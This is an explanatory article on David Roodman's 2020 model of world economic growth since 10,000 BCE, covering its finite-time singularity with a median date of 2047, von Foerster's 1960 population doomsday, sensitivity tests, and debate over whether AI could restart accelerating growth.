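# The finite-time singularity in David Roodman's growth model and its median date of 2047

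## What it means for growth to reach infinity at a definite date

In June 2020 David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, fitted a model of economic growth to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. Over those twelve thousand years the economy has, on average, grown faster as it has become larger, and the model allows for this tendency. When Roodman ran it forward from 2019, output went to infinity within decades. The median date was 2047, the year by which half of the model's possible futures had reached infinity. Roodman does not forecast infinite output, so the question is how to interpret a model that fits the past well but projects something impossible.

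Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, explained the work to general readers on the website of Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. The mathematics is in a draft paper dated the same day, Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). That paper was posted to the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, but it is still dated June 15, 2020 and its data stop in 2019, so the 2047 figure is more than six years old.

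### The record of world output

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. Roodman measures it in 1990 dollars, adjusted for inflation and for price differences between countries. On that measure, GWP was $73.6 trillion in 2019, about twice its level in 2000.

For ancient times, the figure is population multiplied by a subsistence income. Roodman uses an estimate of four million people in 10,000 BCE, and the economic historian Angus Maddison put bare subsistence at $400 per person per year, which gives a total of $1.6 billion. The early population numbers come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Such estimates rely on evidence like Roman and Chinese censuses and the number of people that a given type of farming can feed, though McEvedy and Jones admitted that they occasionally guessed.

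Roodman takes output per person from Maddison for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 onwards. For the gaps before 1500, he assumes that income per person rose and fell with population. This can introduce errors, since historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death, but the series shows world income per person falling from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400. Such errors have a limited effect because most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800, and output growth before then came mostly from population growth.

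The population figures also have wide error margins. Roodman borrows rough ones from a database that climate modellers use: plus or minus 100% for 10,000 BCE, 75% for the year 1, 25% for 1700 and 1% for 2000. The oldest observations therefore count about a third as much as the newest in the fitting. Roodman also leaves out improvements in the quality and variety of goods. The economist Brad De Long had added an extra quadrupling between 1800 and 2000 to allow for them, but products improved before 1800 too, and Roodman had no way to say by how much.

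Even allowing for large errors in the estimates, growth has clearly accelerated. Output rose from $1.6 billion to $73.6 trillion, a 46,000-fold increase, or between 15 and 16 doublings. At a constant growth rate, each doubling would have taken about 775 years, but the latest took 19.

### The equation

Exponential growth has a fixed percentage rate and therefore a fixed doubling time. At 4% a year, a quantity doubles about every 17.7 years. It eventually exceeds any given number, but it is still finite on every date.

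Roodman starts from a different equation:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

In the equation dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), y is the size of the economy, dy/dt is the speed at which it grows, and s is a constant. Dividing by y gives the percentage growth rate, s·y^B. Growth is exponential if B is zero, because this rate is then constant, and superexponential if B is positive, because the rate then rises with y. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, which means each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%.

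The full model adds random shocks, but the plain equation already contains the infinity. The easiest way to find it is to follow y^(−B), a number that shrinks as y grows. Under the equation it loses the same amount, sB, every year. A positive number that loses a fixed amount each year reaches zero on a date that anyone can work out in advance, and as y^(−B) reaches zero, y becomes infinite. With t_c for that date, the solution is

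y = (sB(t_c − t))^(−1/B)

and t_c is the finite-time singularity. Name any bound, however high, and y passes it before t_c. Exponential growth also passes every bound, but higher bounds take longer, and there is no last date by which it has passed them all. The economist Robert Solow, whose growth models Roodman builds on, joked that it is one thing for a quantity to exceed any bound eventually and quite another for it to do so "before Christmas".

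A short rule follows. Putting the solution back into the growth rate s·y^B leaves 1/(B(t_c − t)), and turning that round gives

time left = 1/(B × current growth rate)

The time left depends on B and the current growth rate, but not separately on s or the size of the economy. Suppose that B is 0.5 and the economy is growing at 4% a year. The time left is then 1/(0.5 × 0.04), or 50 years. After 25 years, output has quadrupled, growth has reached 8%, and 25 years remain. Output quadruples again in the next 12.5 years, then again in a little over six. Each quadrupling takes half of the remaining time, so infinitely many fit within the 50 years.

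The rule works only if growth keeps accelerating as the equation requires. If growth stays at 4%, the formula will still give 50 years next year and every year after, so the projected date of the singularity will move one year later with each year that passes.

Growth can keep accelerating forever without reaching a singularity. As Roodman points out, this is true of double-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. A model of population and technology published by the demographer Ronald Lee in 1988 has solutions of this kind. Its growth rates depend on the logarithms of the levels, whereas the equation above uses a power. The three economies in the table all start at size 1, with an initial growth rate of 4% a year, compounded continuously.

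| Years elapsed | Exponential (always 4%) | Double exponential (rate doubles every 25 years) | Superexponential (B = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 4 |
| 40 | 5.0 | 19 | 25 |
| 49 | 7.1 | 65 | 2,500 |
| 50 | 7.4 | 76 | infinite |
| 100 | 55 | 2.5 billion | no value |

After 25 years the double exponential is slightly ahead. The two accelerating columns are hard to tell apart for a long time, although the double exponential never reaches infinity and the other column does so at a definite date.

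Without the random shocks, Roodman's curve behaves like the last column. It follows the historical record and reaches infinity in 2047. On this curve, GWP is $500 trillion in 2037, ten times its 2007 level. It reaches $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046 and $1.9 quintillion eleven months later.

### Explosion, explosive growth and the technological singularity

Roodman uses "explosion" to mean a path in the model along which gross world product (GWP) reaches infinity. No real economy could produce infinite output.

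In the debate about AI and the economy, "explosive growth" usually means growth of 30% a year or more. At that rate output would double in under three years, but growth would still be finite. On the smooth curve with B at 0.55, growth passes 30% only six or seven years before the singularity. Growth in the model always becomes explosive before it reaches infinity, but an economy could grow explosively for a decade and then slow down without heading toward a singularity.

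The "technological singularity" is the point at which machines surpass people in intelligence. Roodman raises that prospect at the start of the paper and suggests it might permanently change the growth rate. But the only variable in his equation is output, with no term for computers or intelligence, so 2047 is not an estimate of when machines will surpass people.

### Friday 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist and cyberneticist at the University of Illinois, had already applied the equation to population in "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", an article he published in *Science* in November 1960 with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. Shendruk (2026) recounts in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that they fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, and that the curve went to infinity on the date in the title.

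The curve rests on a serious argument about how people interact. If two groups each grow at 2% a year, then under exponential growth the combined group also grows at 2%, as if neither affected the other. But people compete for resources, which slows growth, and copy one another's inventions, which speeds it up. If the copying matters more, a larger population grows faster. The mathematician Sarah Hart (2026), in *News just in*, contrasts people with bacteria in a dish, which double every few hours but cannot invent ways to improve their food supply. Because people can, the original article predicted, in its best-known line, that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but be "squeezed to death".

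The formula gave 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years, and the choice of a Friday the 13th was a joke. *The New York Times* reported in 1960 that von Foerster had searched the middle of this range for a suitable date and found that one, according to a *Science* news story that Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) reproduces. The date was also von Foerster's birthday, as Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Cohen added that the science does not support the exact day, given the 5.5-year margin on either side. Roodman suspects that von Foerster and his two coauthors chose the date somewhat informally and then fitted the rest of the curve around it.

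The day passed without incident. Strictly, the prediction's margin of error extends to the spring of 2032, but population is far below the curve. The formula put it above 25 billion by 2020. The actual figure is now around 8.3 billion, and DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, notes that demographers in dozens of countries worry about falling birth rates instead. Shendruk writes that, on the curve, the doubling time should have shrunk from about 30 years in 1960 to five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

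Demographers objected early on that a population can hardly double in less than the nine months it takes to make a baby. One of them, the public health expert Harold Dorn, wrongly predicted in 1962 that the forecast would prove unreliable in record time. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula stayed fairly accurate through the 1980s and began to falter only around 1993. Umpleby published a follow-up article in *Science* in 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", according to the list in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*.

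By then the growth rate had been falling for almost twenty years. Roodman notes that it peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and had halved by 2020. The change shows up much sooner in the rule for the time left than in the population itself, which stayed close to the curve for a quarter of a century after its growth rate began to fall. In the 1960 fit B is very close to 1, so growth of 2.1% implied about 48 years to go, or a doomsday in 2016, ten years before the date the fit had predicted. At half that growth rate the time left is about 95 years, which counted from 2020 puts doomsday in the 2110s. In Cohen's account, the model made no allowance for people choosing to have fewer children.

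A model can fit the past well despite these problems. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko reexamined population growth using data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that population at first grew exponentially and very slowly, and entered the kind of growth von Foerster described only around 1700. Extrapolating that later phase gives a singularity in 2030. But the growth rate has been falling since 1968, so the date can only describe the trend in the centuries before the slowdown.

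People still disagree about what the failure teaches. In an October 2026 retrospective in *Science*, the economist Javier Birchenall called it a cautionary tale about "extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". Luis Rocha, who knew von Foerster and had discussed the article with him, replied in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that this takes a tongue-in-cheek argument at face value. According to Rocha, von Foerster meant that no fixed model can hold for a society able to regulate itself, and that people should curb population growth before natural limits do it for them. Rocha is reporting a friend's intentions decades later, but he is supported by the article's subtitle, which has population approaching infinity only "if it grows as it has grown". Birchenall's warning holds whatever von Foerster believed, because it concerns the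 extrapolation itself.

Roodman wrote in 2020 that von Foerster's prophecy looked no more possible as its date approached. But population growth had slowed much more than growth in total output, partly because countries such as China were catching up with richer ones. Roodman also thought output was a better gauge of a society's capacity to innovate, and innovation drives the acceleration. The new model therefore kept von Foerster's equation but replaced population with GWP.

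## How the model arrives at 2047

The smooth curve gives an economy of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE only one possible future and one possible singularity date. Roodman added random shocks to the equation because real history includes unexpected events such as the fall of Rome, the Black Death, the industrial revolution and two world wars.

Roodman wanted to treat history as one of many paths that could have followed from the same start. On another path, someone invents the wheel a thousand years earlier, and the breakthroughs that build on it also come sooner. He also needed a method that could handle unevenly spaced data, since the first two figures are 5,000 years apart and the last two only nine. He hoped that including shocks in the model would make infinite output possible but not inevitable.

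Earlier work had trouble with the uneven gaps between data points. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer fitted an accelerating equation to a million years of population figures, using a standard method that adds one random error to each predicted growth rate. Roodman points out that this is inconsistent, because a shock in one five-year period changes the growth that follows, so two five-year steps do not add up to the ten-year step the method assumes. A diffusion model avoids the problem by describing a quantity that drifts in some direction while continuous random shocks push it up and down. The same tiny steps can add up to a gap of nine years or 5,000. Economists have used such equations to value stock options since the early 1970s.

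### The equation with shocks

Roodman's version is

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

Here Y is GWP in billions of 1990 dollars, and dY is its change over a very short time dt.

The first term, s·Y^(1+B), comes from the accelerating equation described earlier. It represents the part of output that people reinvest in whatever makes them productive, and B is again the scale effect. With the fitted values, reinvestment adds about 0.02% a year to output in 10,000 BCE and about 7% a year in 2019, more than twice the world's actual growth that year.

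The second term, δ·Y, is depreciation. Tools wear out, skills fade and people forget techniques, so δ is negative. The fitted rate is only about 0.003% a year. Roodman concedes that a rate this low is implausible for buildings or skills, but it can make sense if ideas are the stock that matters in the long run.

The last term represents the shocks. dW is a step in a continuous random walk, as likely to go up as down, and the expression in front of it sets the size of the step. Roodman chose that expression because it makes the equation solvable. As a result, B controls both the acceleration and the size of the shocks, and he warns that the model may misjudge how random economic history has been. It probably does. With the fitted values, a typical yearly shock is about 0.5% of output in 10,000 BCE and about 10% in 2019, but in his own data, yearly growth since 1950 has stayed between −0.7%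 and 7.3%.

### Turning infinity into zero

Infinity is awkward to calculate with, so the next step replaces Y with

X = Y^(−B)

The variable X, from the model's smooth equation, shrinks as output grows and reaches zero when output becomes infinite. X fell from about 0.77 in 10,000 BCE to 0.00206 in 2019, which is 99.7% of the way to zero.

With shocks and depreciation, X no longer loses a fixed amount each year. Instead it follows

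dX = (b·X + c)·dt + √(2a·X)·dW

where a, b and c are combinations of the original parameters. The mathematician William Feller solved this equation in 1951. X now moves randomly with a downward drift, and an explosion is the moment at which it first touches zero.

The equation allows two standard solutions after X reaches zero. X either bounces off zero, which would mean that output comes straight back from infinity, or stays there. Roodman fitted both, and the one in which X stays at zero matched the data better.

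Roodman fits the model by maximum likelihood. For any choice of the four parameters, Feller's solution gives the probability of each GWP figure given the one before it. The best estimates are the parameters that make the whole recorded sequence most probable, with less weight on the older, rougher figures. The preferred sample has 36 figures, so the results are based on 35 observations, each a step from one figure to the next.

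Roodman tested the method on simulated histories with a known value of B. The maximum-likelihood estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05 and almost no bias. On the same data, estimates from Kremer's method had a standard deviation of 0.136 and were slightly too high on average.

### What the fit shows

The preferred estimate of B is 0.552, with a standard error of 0.049. Setting s to zero reduces the equation to ordinary exponential growth with shocks, so acceleration is not built into the equation. A statistical test firmly rejects this simpler model because it fits the data much worse.

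Roodman then ran the fitted model forward from 10,000 BCE to see what other histories it could have produced. Of the twenty runs, or "rollouts," that he plotted, one explodes by 3000 BCE and others have still not exploded by 5000 CE. The median explosion year is 1527, with a standard error of more than 3,000 years. When the rollouts start from the known output of 2019 instead, the median is 2047, with a standard error of eight years.

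With randomness included, the model still almost always reaches infinity: given output in 2019, the probability that a path never explodes is about 10^−69. A path can avoid exploding only if output dwindles toward zero, which would require shocks to reduce it to around $69 million, the level at which depreciation cancels out reinvestment. Output in 2019 was about a million times higher. Even starting from the tiny economy of 10,000 BCE, the chance of no explosion is about one in six billion according to the paper, or one in 100 million according to the blog post.

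The figure of 10^−69 applies only to the equation. It assumes the same four parameters hold forever, so if the economy stopped accelerating for a reason outside the equation, that would not show that the figure is wrong.

### Reproducing the date

An appendix to Roodman's paper gives a formula for the time by which any chosen share of paths has exploded. For half of them, and leaving out depreciation, it reduces to

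median wait = X₀ / (a × m)

X₀ is the value of X in 2019, and a measures the strength of the shocks to X. The number m is the median of a gamma distribution, a standard distribution for positive quantities, with a shape parameter taken from the fit. The paper prints the estimates and the final date but not the arithmetic between them, which takes four steps:

1. GWP in 2019 was $73,640 billion, so X₀ = 73,640^(−0.552) ≈ 0.00206.
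2. The fit gives the logarithm of a as −12.66, so a = e^(−12.66) ≈ 3.18 × 10^−6.
3. The shape parameter is 23.78, and a gamma distribution with that shape has a median of about 23.45.
4. The wait is 0.00206 / (3.18 × 10^−6 × 23.45) ≈ 27.6 years.

The GWP figures refer to the middle of each year, so the 27.6 years run from mid-2019 to early 2047. Putting depreciation back in delays the date by about three days.

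Without the shocks, and with the other parameters unchanged, the wait is 25.4 years and the singularity comes in late 2044. (The smooth curve described earlier ends in 2047 because Roodman took its date from the model with shocks.) Shocks cause a delay even though they are as likely to help as to hurt, because a 10% loss of output raises X by 6.0%, while a 10% gain lowers it by only 5.1%. Equal gains and losses therefore leave X further from zero on average.

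### Two ranges around 2047

Roodman gives 2047 a 95% confidence range of plus or minus 16 years, or 2031 to 2063. This range reflects the sampling error in the median, because the 35 observations do not determine the parameters exactly and slightly different parameters would put the median in a different year. It is not the period in which the explosion would almost certainly happen if the model were right.

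Even if the parameters were known exactly, the timing would be uncertain because nobody can know the future shocks. With the parameters held at their estimates, the formula used for the median gives a 2.5% chance of explosion within 18.9 years and a 97.5% chance within 42.6 years, so the middle 95% of explosions fall between about 2038 and 2062. This range extends nine years before the median and 15 years after it. It may be too wide, because the fitted shocks are large for a modern economy.

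The two ranges look similar, but they measure different sources of uncertainty, and a forecast would need to include both. Treating the two sources as independent, with roughly bell-shaped distributions, gives a combined range of about 20 years either side of 2047. Roodman's chart of 10,000 simulated futures includes both, since each path uses slightly different parameters and its own shocks.

Neither range covers the chance that the model is wrong, as a footnote to the post acknowledges. All of these calculations assume that one equation with fixed parameters describes the economy from the Stone Age until the explosion.

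### How the date depends on the data

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the GWP series. They start in either 1 million BCE or 10,000 BCE, and after 1950 they use either every year or only every tenth year plus 2019. The median dates for the singularity range from 2041 to 2073. The table lists these results and those for altered data and other series.

| Data used in the fit | Scale effect (B) | Median explosion year |
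|---|---|---|
| **GWP, by sample** | | |
| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| **Preferred sample, altered** | | |
| Older figures scaled up | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Older figures scaled down | 0.49 | 2050 |
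| Series ends in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's series, ends in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |
| **Other series, from 10,000 BCE** | | |
| World population | 0.56 | 2175 |
| GWP per person | 1.70 | 2028 |
| GDP per person in France | 0.95 | 2065 |

Roodman leaves out the earliest figures because of the emergence of language, which he dates to 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. Before then, an invention may have spread no faster than the descendants of its inventors, so one set of parameters may not suit both periods. Figures from that far back are also especially conjectural. And the fit to the full series with annual data implies, strangely, that an economy like that of 1 million BCE had a 98% chance of never taking off, with only one of 99 simulated histories doing so.

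The case for using every tenth year rests on the model's assumption that the next change in output depends only on the current level. This may be false over short periods, because economies go through booms and slumps around a trend. After a boom, output is high and growth is slow, which in annual data can look as if a larger economy grows more slowly. That would lower the estimate of B and make the date later. In both pairs of samples, the annual data do give a lower B and a later date, by 19 years in one pair and 26 in the other.

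These are sensible reasons, but Roodman says only that he "mildly" prefers the sample that gives 2047. The 16-year margin does not include the choice between annual and ten-yearly data, which affects the date more than that margin suggests.

Errors in the ancient figures matter much less. Roodman tested this by raising or lowering every figure in proportion to its uncertainty, which multiplied estimated output in 10,000 BCE by 2.7 or cut it to 37% of the original, but barely changed recent figures. The median date shifted by only three or four years. Raising the figures made it earlier, because higher ancient output implies slower early growth and a sharper acceleration later.

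Switching to De Long's estimates of past output has a larger effect. De Long's series ends in 2000, so Roodman cut his own off there too for a fair comparison. The median was then 2022 with De Long's figures and 2031 with Roodman's. The cut-off matters more than the choice of series. Extending Roodman's data from 2000 to 2019 moves the median from 2031 to 2047, so 19 more years of data make the date 16 years later. This is close to what the rule for the time left gives for an economy whose growth is not accelerating, where the date moves one year later with each year that passes.

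Using a different method, Johansen and Sornette had already found in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001) that the growth of population, economic output and financial indices was compatible with a singularity in 2052, plus or minus ten years. This is weak support for 2047, because their long-run output figures came from De Long, so the two studies draw on much of the same history.

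When fitted to population alone, the model gives a median date of 2175, compared with 2047 for GWP. The scale effect is almost identical in the two fits, so the gap comes from the growth rates that the fitted equations give for 2019, about 1.2% a year for population and 7% for GWP. Roodman presumes that the worldwide fall in birth rates explains the later date for population.

Roodman puts less trust in the fits to income per person. The equation describes a quantity that people reinvest to make it grow, which suits total output better than output per person. In simulations starting in 10,000 BCE, the typical path for income per person explodes before 6600 BCE for both the world and France, so the dates of 2028 and 2065 from these fits deserve little weight.

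## What Roodman takes the infinity to mean

Adding random shocks did not remove the infinity from Roodman's model. He argues that the infinity is more than an accident of curve-fitting, because an economy tends to accelerate if it reinvests output in everything it depends on. But the equation must stop applying before output becomes infinite. Beyond that point the economy might grow enormously or collapse, so he takes the infinity as a sign of instability.

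### Why steady growth is hard to explain

In the 1950s, Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed the growth model that most economics students learn. It treats the economy as one factory. In the version Roodman draws, the factory has four inputs: labour, capital, human capital (skills and education) and technology (know-how). People consume much of the output and reinvest the rest in capital and human capital. These two inputs are endogenous, meaning the model determines how fast they grow. Labour and technology are exogenous, meaning the economist sets their growth rates from outside the model.

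This choice makes growth steady. Extra machines and diplomas add less and less to output if the number of workers does not keep up, so reinvestment alone cannot sustain growth, and the economy settles at the pace set by labour and technology. Solow modestly left the causes of technical progress to later research. But his model then implies that a society's wealth has no effect on how fast its technology improves, although richer societies spend more on research. Paul Romer and others later made technology endogenous. Roodman's version, which builds on work by Lee and Kremer, also lets output feed back into labour.

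Roodman shows the effect with an imaginary economy that starts with one unit of each input and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it reinvests enough to add one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and human capital is like building a second copy of the economy, so output doubles. Doubling technology doubles output again, to four units, because every factory can use the same ideas at once.

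In the next generation the economy reinvests four times as much, so each input rises by 4, from 2 to 6. This triples the inputs and raises output ninefold, to 36. Roodman stops there, but the table continues for two more generations and adds a column for an economy whose technology never improves.

| Generation | Each input | Output | Output if technology stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
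| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 | 42 | 1,764 | 8 |
| 4 | 1,806 | 3.3 million | 16 |

Output grows exponentially without better technology, doubling every generation. When technology improves, the growth factor itself rises each generation, from 4 to 9, then 49, then 1,849.

Roodman's paper contains a fuller model, in which output is

Y = A × K^0.3 × P^0.3 × H^0.3

A is technology, K capital, P population and H human capital. Natural resources are constant and account for the remaining exponent of 0.1. Each of the other inputs grows through reinvestment and shrinks slightly through depreciation. For technology the gain is s·A^φ·Y, where Y is output, s is the share of it that goes into research, and φ measures how existing knowledge affects the search for more. If φ is negative, new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates.

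Such an economy almost never grows at a steady rate. With Roodman's other settings, steady growth requires φ to be exactly −9. At higher values, output typically either goes to infinity or decays toward zero. American data for 1930 to 2015, a period in which research became much less productive, imply a φ of about −3, which is still high enough for output to explode.

Small differences in starting conditions can decide the outcome. Roodman ran the model on two Stone Age economies with many people and little of anything else. When the other inputs started at 0.03117, a value he chose to produce a singularity around 1800, the economy barely changed for a long time and then went to infinity around that date. When they started at 0.03107, the economy decayed.

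Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's at Open Philanthropy, came to a similar view of steady growth a year later. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), he reviewed theories that try to explain steady growth and found that most work only if some parameter has one exact value, usually with no good reason why it should. He also points to some historical evidence for the feedback from population to technology. Kremer compared five regions that were cut off from one another about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by initial population. The chance of a coincidental match is 1 in 120, though Eurasia may also have had better plants and animals to domesticate.

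All this supports the idea that growth can accelerate without help from outside the model, but it supports the one-variable equation less well. Roodman justifies using a single variable by arguing that, as an economy with many inputs approaches infinity, the inputs all take off together and a simple equation describes each of them increasingly well. But most of the historical record is far from the singularity. For thousands of years, population growth absorbed most gains in output, and income per person barely changed. Roodman admits that a one-variable equation may fail to reproduce this process.

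### The break in the link between output and population

Davidson's main objection is that one part of the feedback loop stopped working in about 1880. When food was scarce, more output meant more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Then families in developed countries began having fewer children even as incomes rose. More output made people richer instead of increasing their number, and without a growing supply of people the loop was too weak to keep growth accelerating.

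He thinks growth then became semi-endogenous. In models of this kind, people inside the economy produce new technology, but ideas get harder to find, so technology can improve at a steady rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing. This matches the past 80 years, when the number of researchers grew exponentially and income per person in the leading economies rose at a roughly constant rate. Davidson gives this kind of explanation a probability of about 75%. It accounts for both the earlier acceleration in growth and the recent steady rate, and it implies that growth will slow during this century as population growth slows.

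Roodman had already considered a theory like this, put forward by the economist Charles Jones, and found it hard to reconcile with American history. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet income per person kept growing at about 1.7%. If population growth drives income growth, income growth should have slowed. The theory can still fit both trends if a rising share of people went into research, because the number of researchers could then grow much faster than the population. That share could not rise forever, which is another reason to expect a slowdown.

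Roodman's fuller model allows for falling birth rates, but only weakly. As technology advances, some investment shifts from the number of children to their education. He chose the size of this effect arbitrarily. Doubling technology cuts the share of output invested in population by only about 7%, and because it also doubles output, total investment in population still rises by almost 90%. Richer societies in the simulation therefore keep having more people, which is the assumption that Davidson disputes.

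This is a serious objection to extending the old trend, because it identifies what changed and roughly when. It is a much weaker reason to expect steady growth. Davidson suspects the steady growth of the past century was temporary, and he finds both stagnation and explosive growth plausible.

He also concedes that AI could repair the broken link. If machines could replace workers in both production and research, an economy could turn output into more labour by building more machines, and the old feedback loop would resume with AI systems in place of people. Davidson puts the chance of growth above 30% a year at more than one in three if such machines arrive. The main doubt is that a few essential tasks that nobody can automate might hold back everything else.

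*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) makes the conditions more precise. In its model, advances in one field of research help others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedbacks together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

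If Davidson is right, whether growth accelerates again depends on what AI can do and how quickly it spreads. The record of GWP since 10,000 BCE can show that the feedback loop once worked, but it contains almost no information about either of these factors, so it can't be used to predict when machines will be able to restart the loop.

### Where the equation stops applying

Even a sound theory of acceleration cannot make infinite output possible. Roodman therefore treats the infinity as a sign that the model has left the range of conditions in which it is accurate. He quotes Johansen and Sornette, who wrote that singularities do not exist in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". *Economic history and the road to the singularity* (2021), a TDS podcast interview with Roodman, compared this to a gas condensing. Some quantities in the equations for the gas go to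 infinity when it becomes a liquid, but only because the equations stop applying at that point.

Davidson accepts this reasoning. He argues that many good theories work only within limits, so a model's impossible endpoint is weak evidence against its predictions for earlier dates.

Von Foerster's population curve shows how little we can learn from a singularity about the change to come. The regime did change, but the change was a slowdown, which began after population growth peaked in 1968, 58 years before the predicted doomsday. Growth had to depart from the curve before population reached infinity, but the curve could not be used to predict what form the change would take or how early it would come.

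Roodman suggests three things that the model leaves out and that would matter more as growth sped up. The simplest is the time people take to adopt new inventions. The equation treats innovation as a continuous stream of tiny steps that spread around the world instantly. Ignoring this delay may not matter much when the economy grows by 1% a year, but it would at 1% an hour.

The imaginary economy in the table reinvests once a generation, so its output is finite after any number of generations. If it reinvested continuously at the same rate, its output would reach infinity at the end of the first generation. Ord (2026) argues similarly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the growth of self-improving AI systems cannot reach infinity in finite time unless the time needed to go once around the feedback loop shrinks rapidly toward zero.

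Delays keep output from becoming infinite, but it could still become enormous, as the 3.3 million in the table's last row suggests. Roodman thinks AI is the most likely way for output to become enormous. Computers already carry out their basic operations a million times faster than brains, and researchers keep getting better at making them work like brains. He also suggests that if AI is keeping the accounts a century from now, GWP may include the welfare of artificial minds, which would presumably far outnumber people.

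In the fuller model, people also divide output among the inputs by a fixed formula. The shares can shift as technology advances, but only at preset rates, even as the economy changes radically. Real people would respond to those changes, and perhaps plan ahead. Roodman notes that such fixed coefficients may do little harm in a model that stabilizes, but become more of a problem in one that grows explosively.

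How people respond could even keep growth steady. Davidson describes a 2020 model by the economist Pietro Peretto in which research would normally make growth accelerate, but new firms enter in search of profit and spread the research money more thinly. The number of firms adjusts just enough to keep growth constant, without any parameter needing an exact value. This is an exception to Roodman's claim that such models produce steady growth only when economists build it in. Davidson doubts the details because the model has the number of firms growing faster than the population and implies that a ban on new firms would send output to infinity.

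The model's remaining omission is the physical limit on energy. Production uses up concentrated, usable energy, nearly all of which comes from the sun and the earth's interior at a limited rate. As the economists Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen and Herman Daly stressed, this effectively caps what an economy on earth can produce. Roodman grants that the value of output could in theory exceed this cap, because it depends on what consumers want and they might come to like things that need almost no energy, but he does not take this possibility seriously.

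### Turning explosion into implosion

A fixed stock of natural resources slows growth in Roodman's fuller model but does not stop it from reaching infinity. He therefore tried a version in which economic activity uses resources up. The stock regrows by 0.1% each year, and each unit of output uses up 0.01 units of resources. The rest of the model is unchanged, and resources start out plentiful, at 1.

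At first, while output is small, the stock of resources grows slowly, which brings the economic take-off forward by about 1,000 years. As output surges, it uses resources much faster than nature replaces them, so the stock plunges and output falls to zero with it.

The collapse follows from the assumptions. With these numbers, resources shrink whenever output exceeds a tenth of the remaining stock, so an economy whose output keeps accelerating must eventually exhaust them. The production equation multiplies its inputs, so output falls to zero when resources do. Roodman criticises growth theory for assuming the steady growth it seems to explain, but he assumes this collapse in much the same way.

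The fit to history, and the 2047 date it produces, are not evidence of coming environmental collapse either. The fitted equation contains only GWP, and Roodman chose the rate of depletion without estimating it from data. On its own, the fitted model makes a permanent decline from 2019 output almost impossible. Collapse may still be a real danger for other reasons.

Roodman hopes the simulation is unrealistic, and notes that people might avoid such limits, for instance by switching to climate-safe energy and using it to clean water and store carbon. He uses the simulation only to show that a model can reproduce the historical acceleration without ending in infinity, and one example is enough for that. The infinities in simpler versions are therefore not a good reason to reject all models of this type.

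### Roodman's conclusions

Roodman draws two conclusions in the post. The first is that if the patterns of long-term history continue, there will be "some sort of economic explosion" again, most plausibly through AI. He adds, "It wouldn't reach infinity, but it could be big." The second is more general. He takes the tendency to explode as "a sign of instability in the human trajectory", and thinks GWP might someday surge, plunge or follow some complicated path in between.

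Roodman allows that history may not repeat itself. Perhaps technology can progress only so far. Aeronautics advanced far more in the 50 years before the 747 entered service and astronauts landed on the moon than in the half century between those events and his writing. World growth in recent decades has also been slower and steadier than the model implies. He says it is hard to know whether this is permanent or a pause lasting a century or so.

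Upward instability has more support than downward instability. The long historical record and the theory of feedback both give some reason to expect faster growth if labour can again grow with output. For downward instability, Roodman relies on the resource simulation and on dangers such as pandemics, nuclear winter and an AI-driven collapse, none of which he estimates from the GWP series.

Roodman presents the model as an outside view, a forecast based on the record of past cases, and contrasts it with an inside view based on present conditions. Even in the United Nations' high projection, population growth slows from about 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100. If income per person grows at the long-run American rate of 1.7%, total growth is then about 2.4%, which is why he describes the inside view as growth of 2.5% a year or less.

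The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people forecast more accurately when they add an outside view to an inside one. Roodman does not claim that his outside view should prevail. Averaging the two views would not work, because giving any weight to infinite output makes the average infinite. He hopes the conflict between them will make people question both. An outside view is usually most convincing when it draws on many separate cases, such as hundreds of building projects, but the world economy has only one history.

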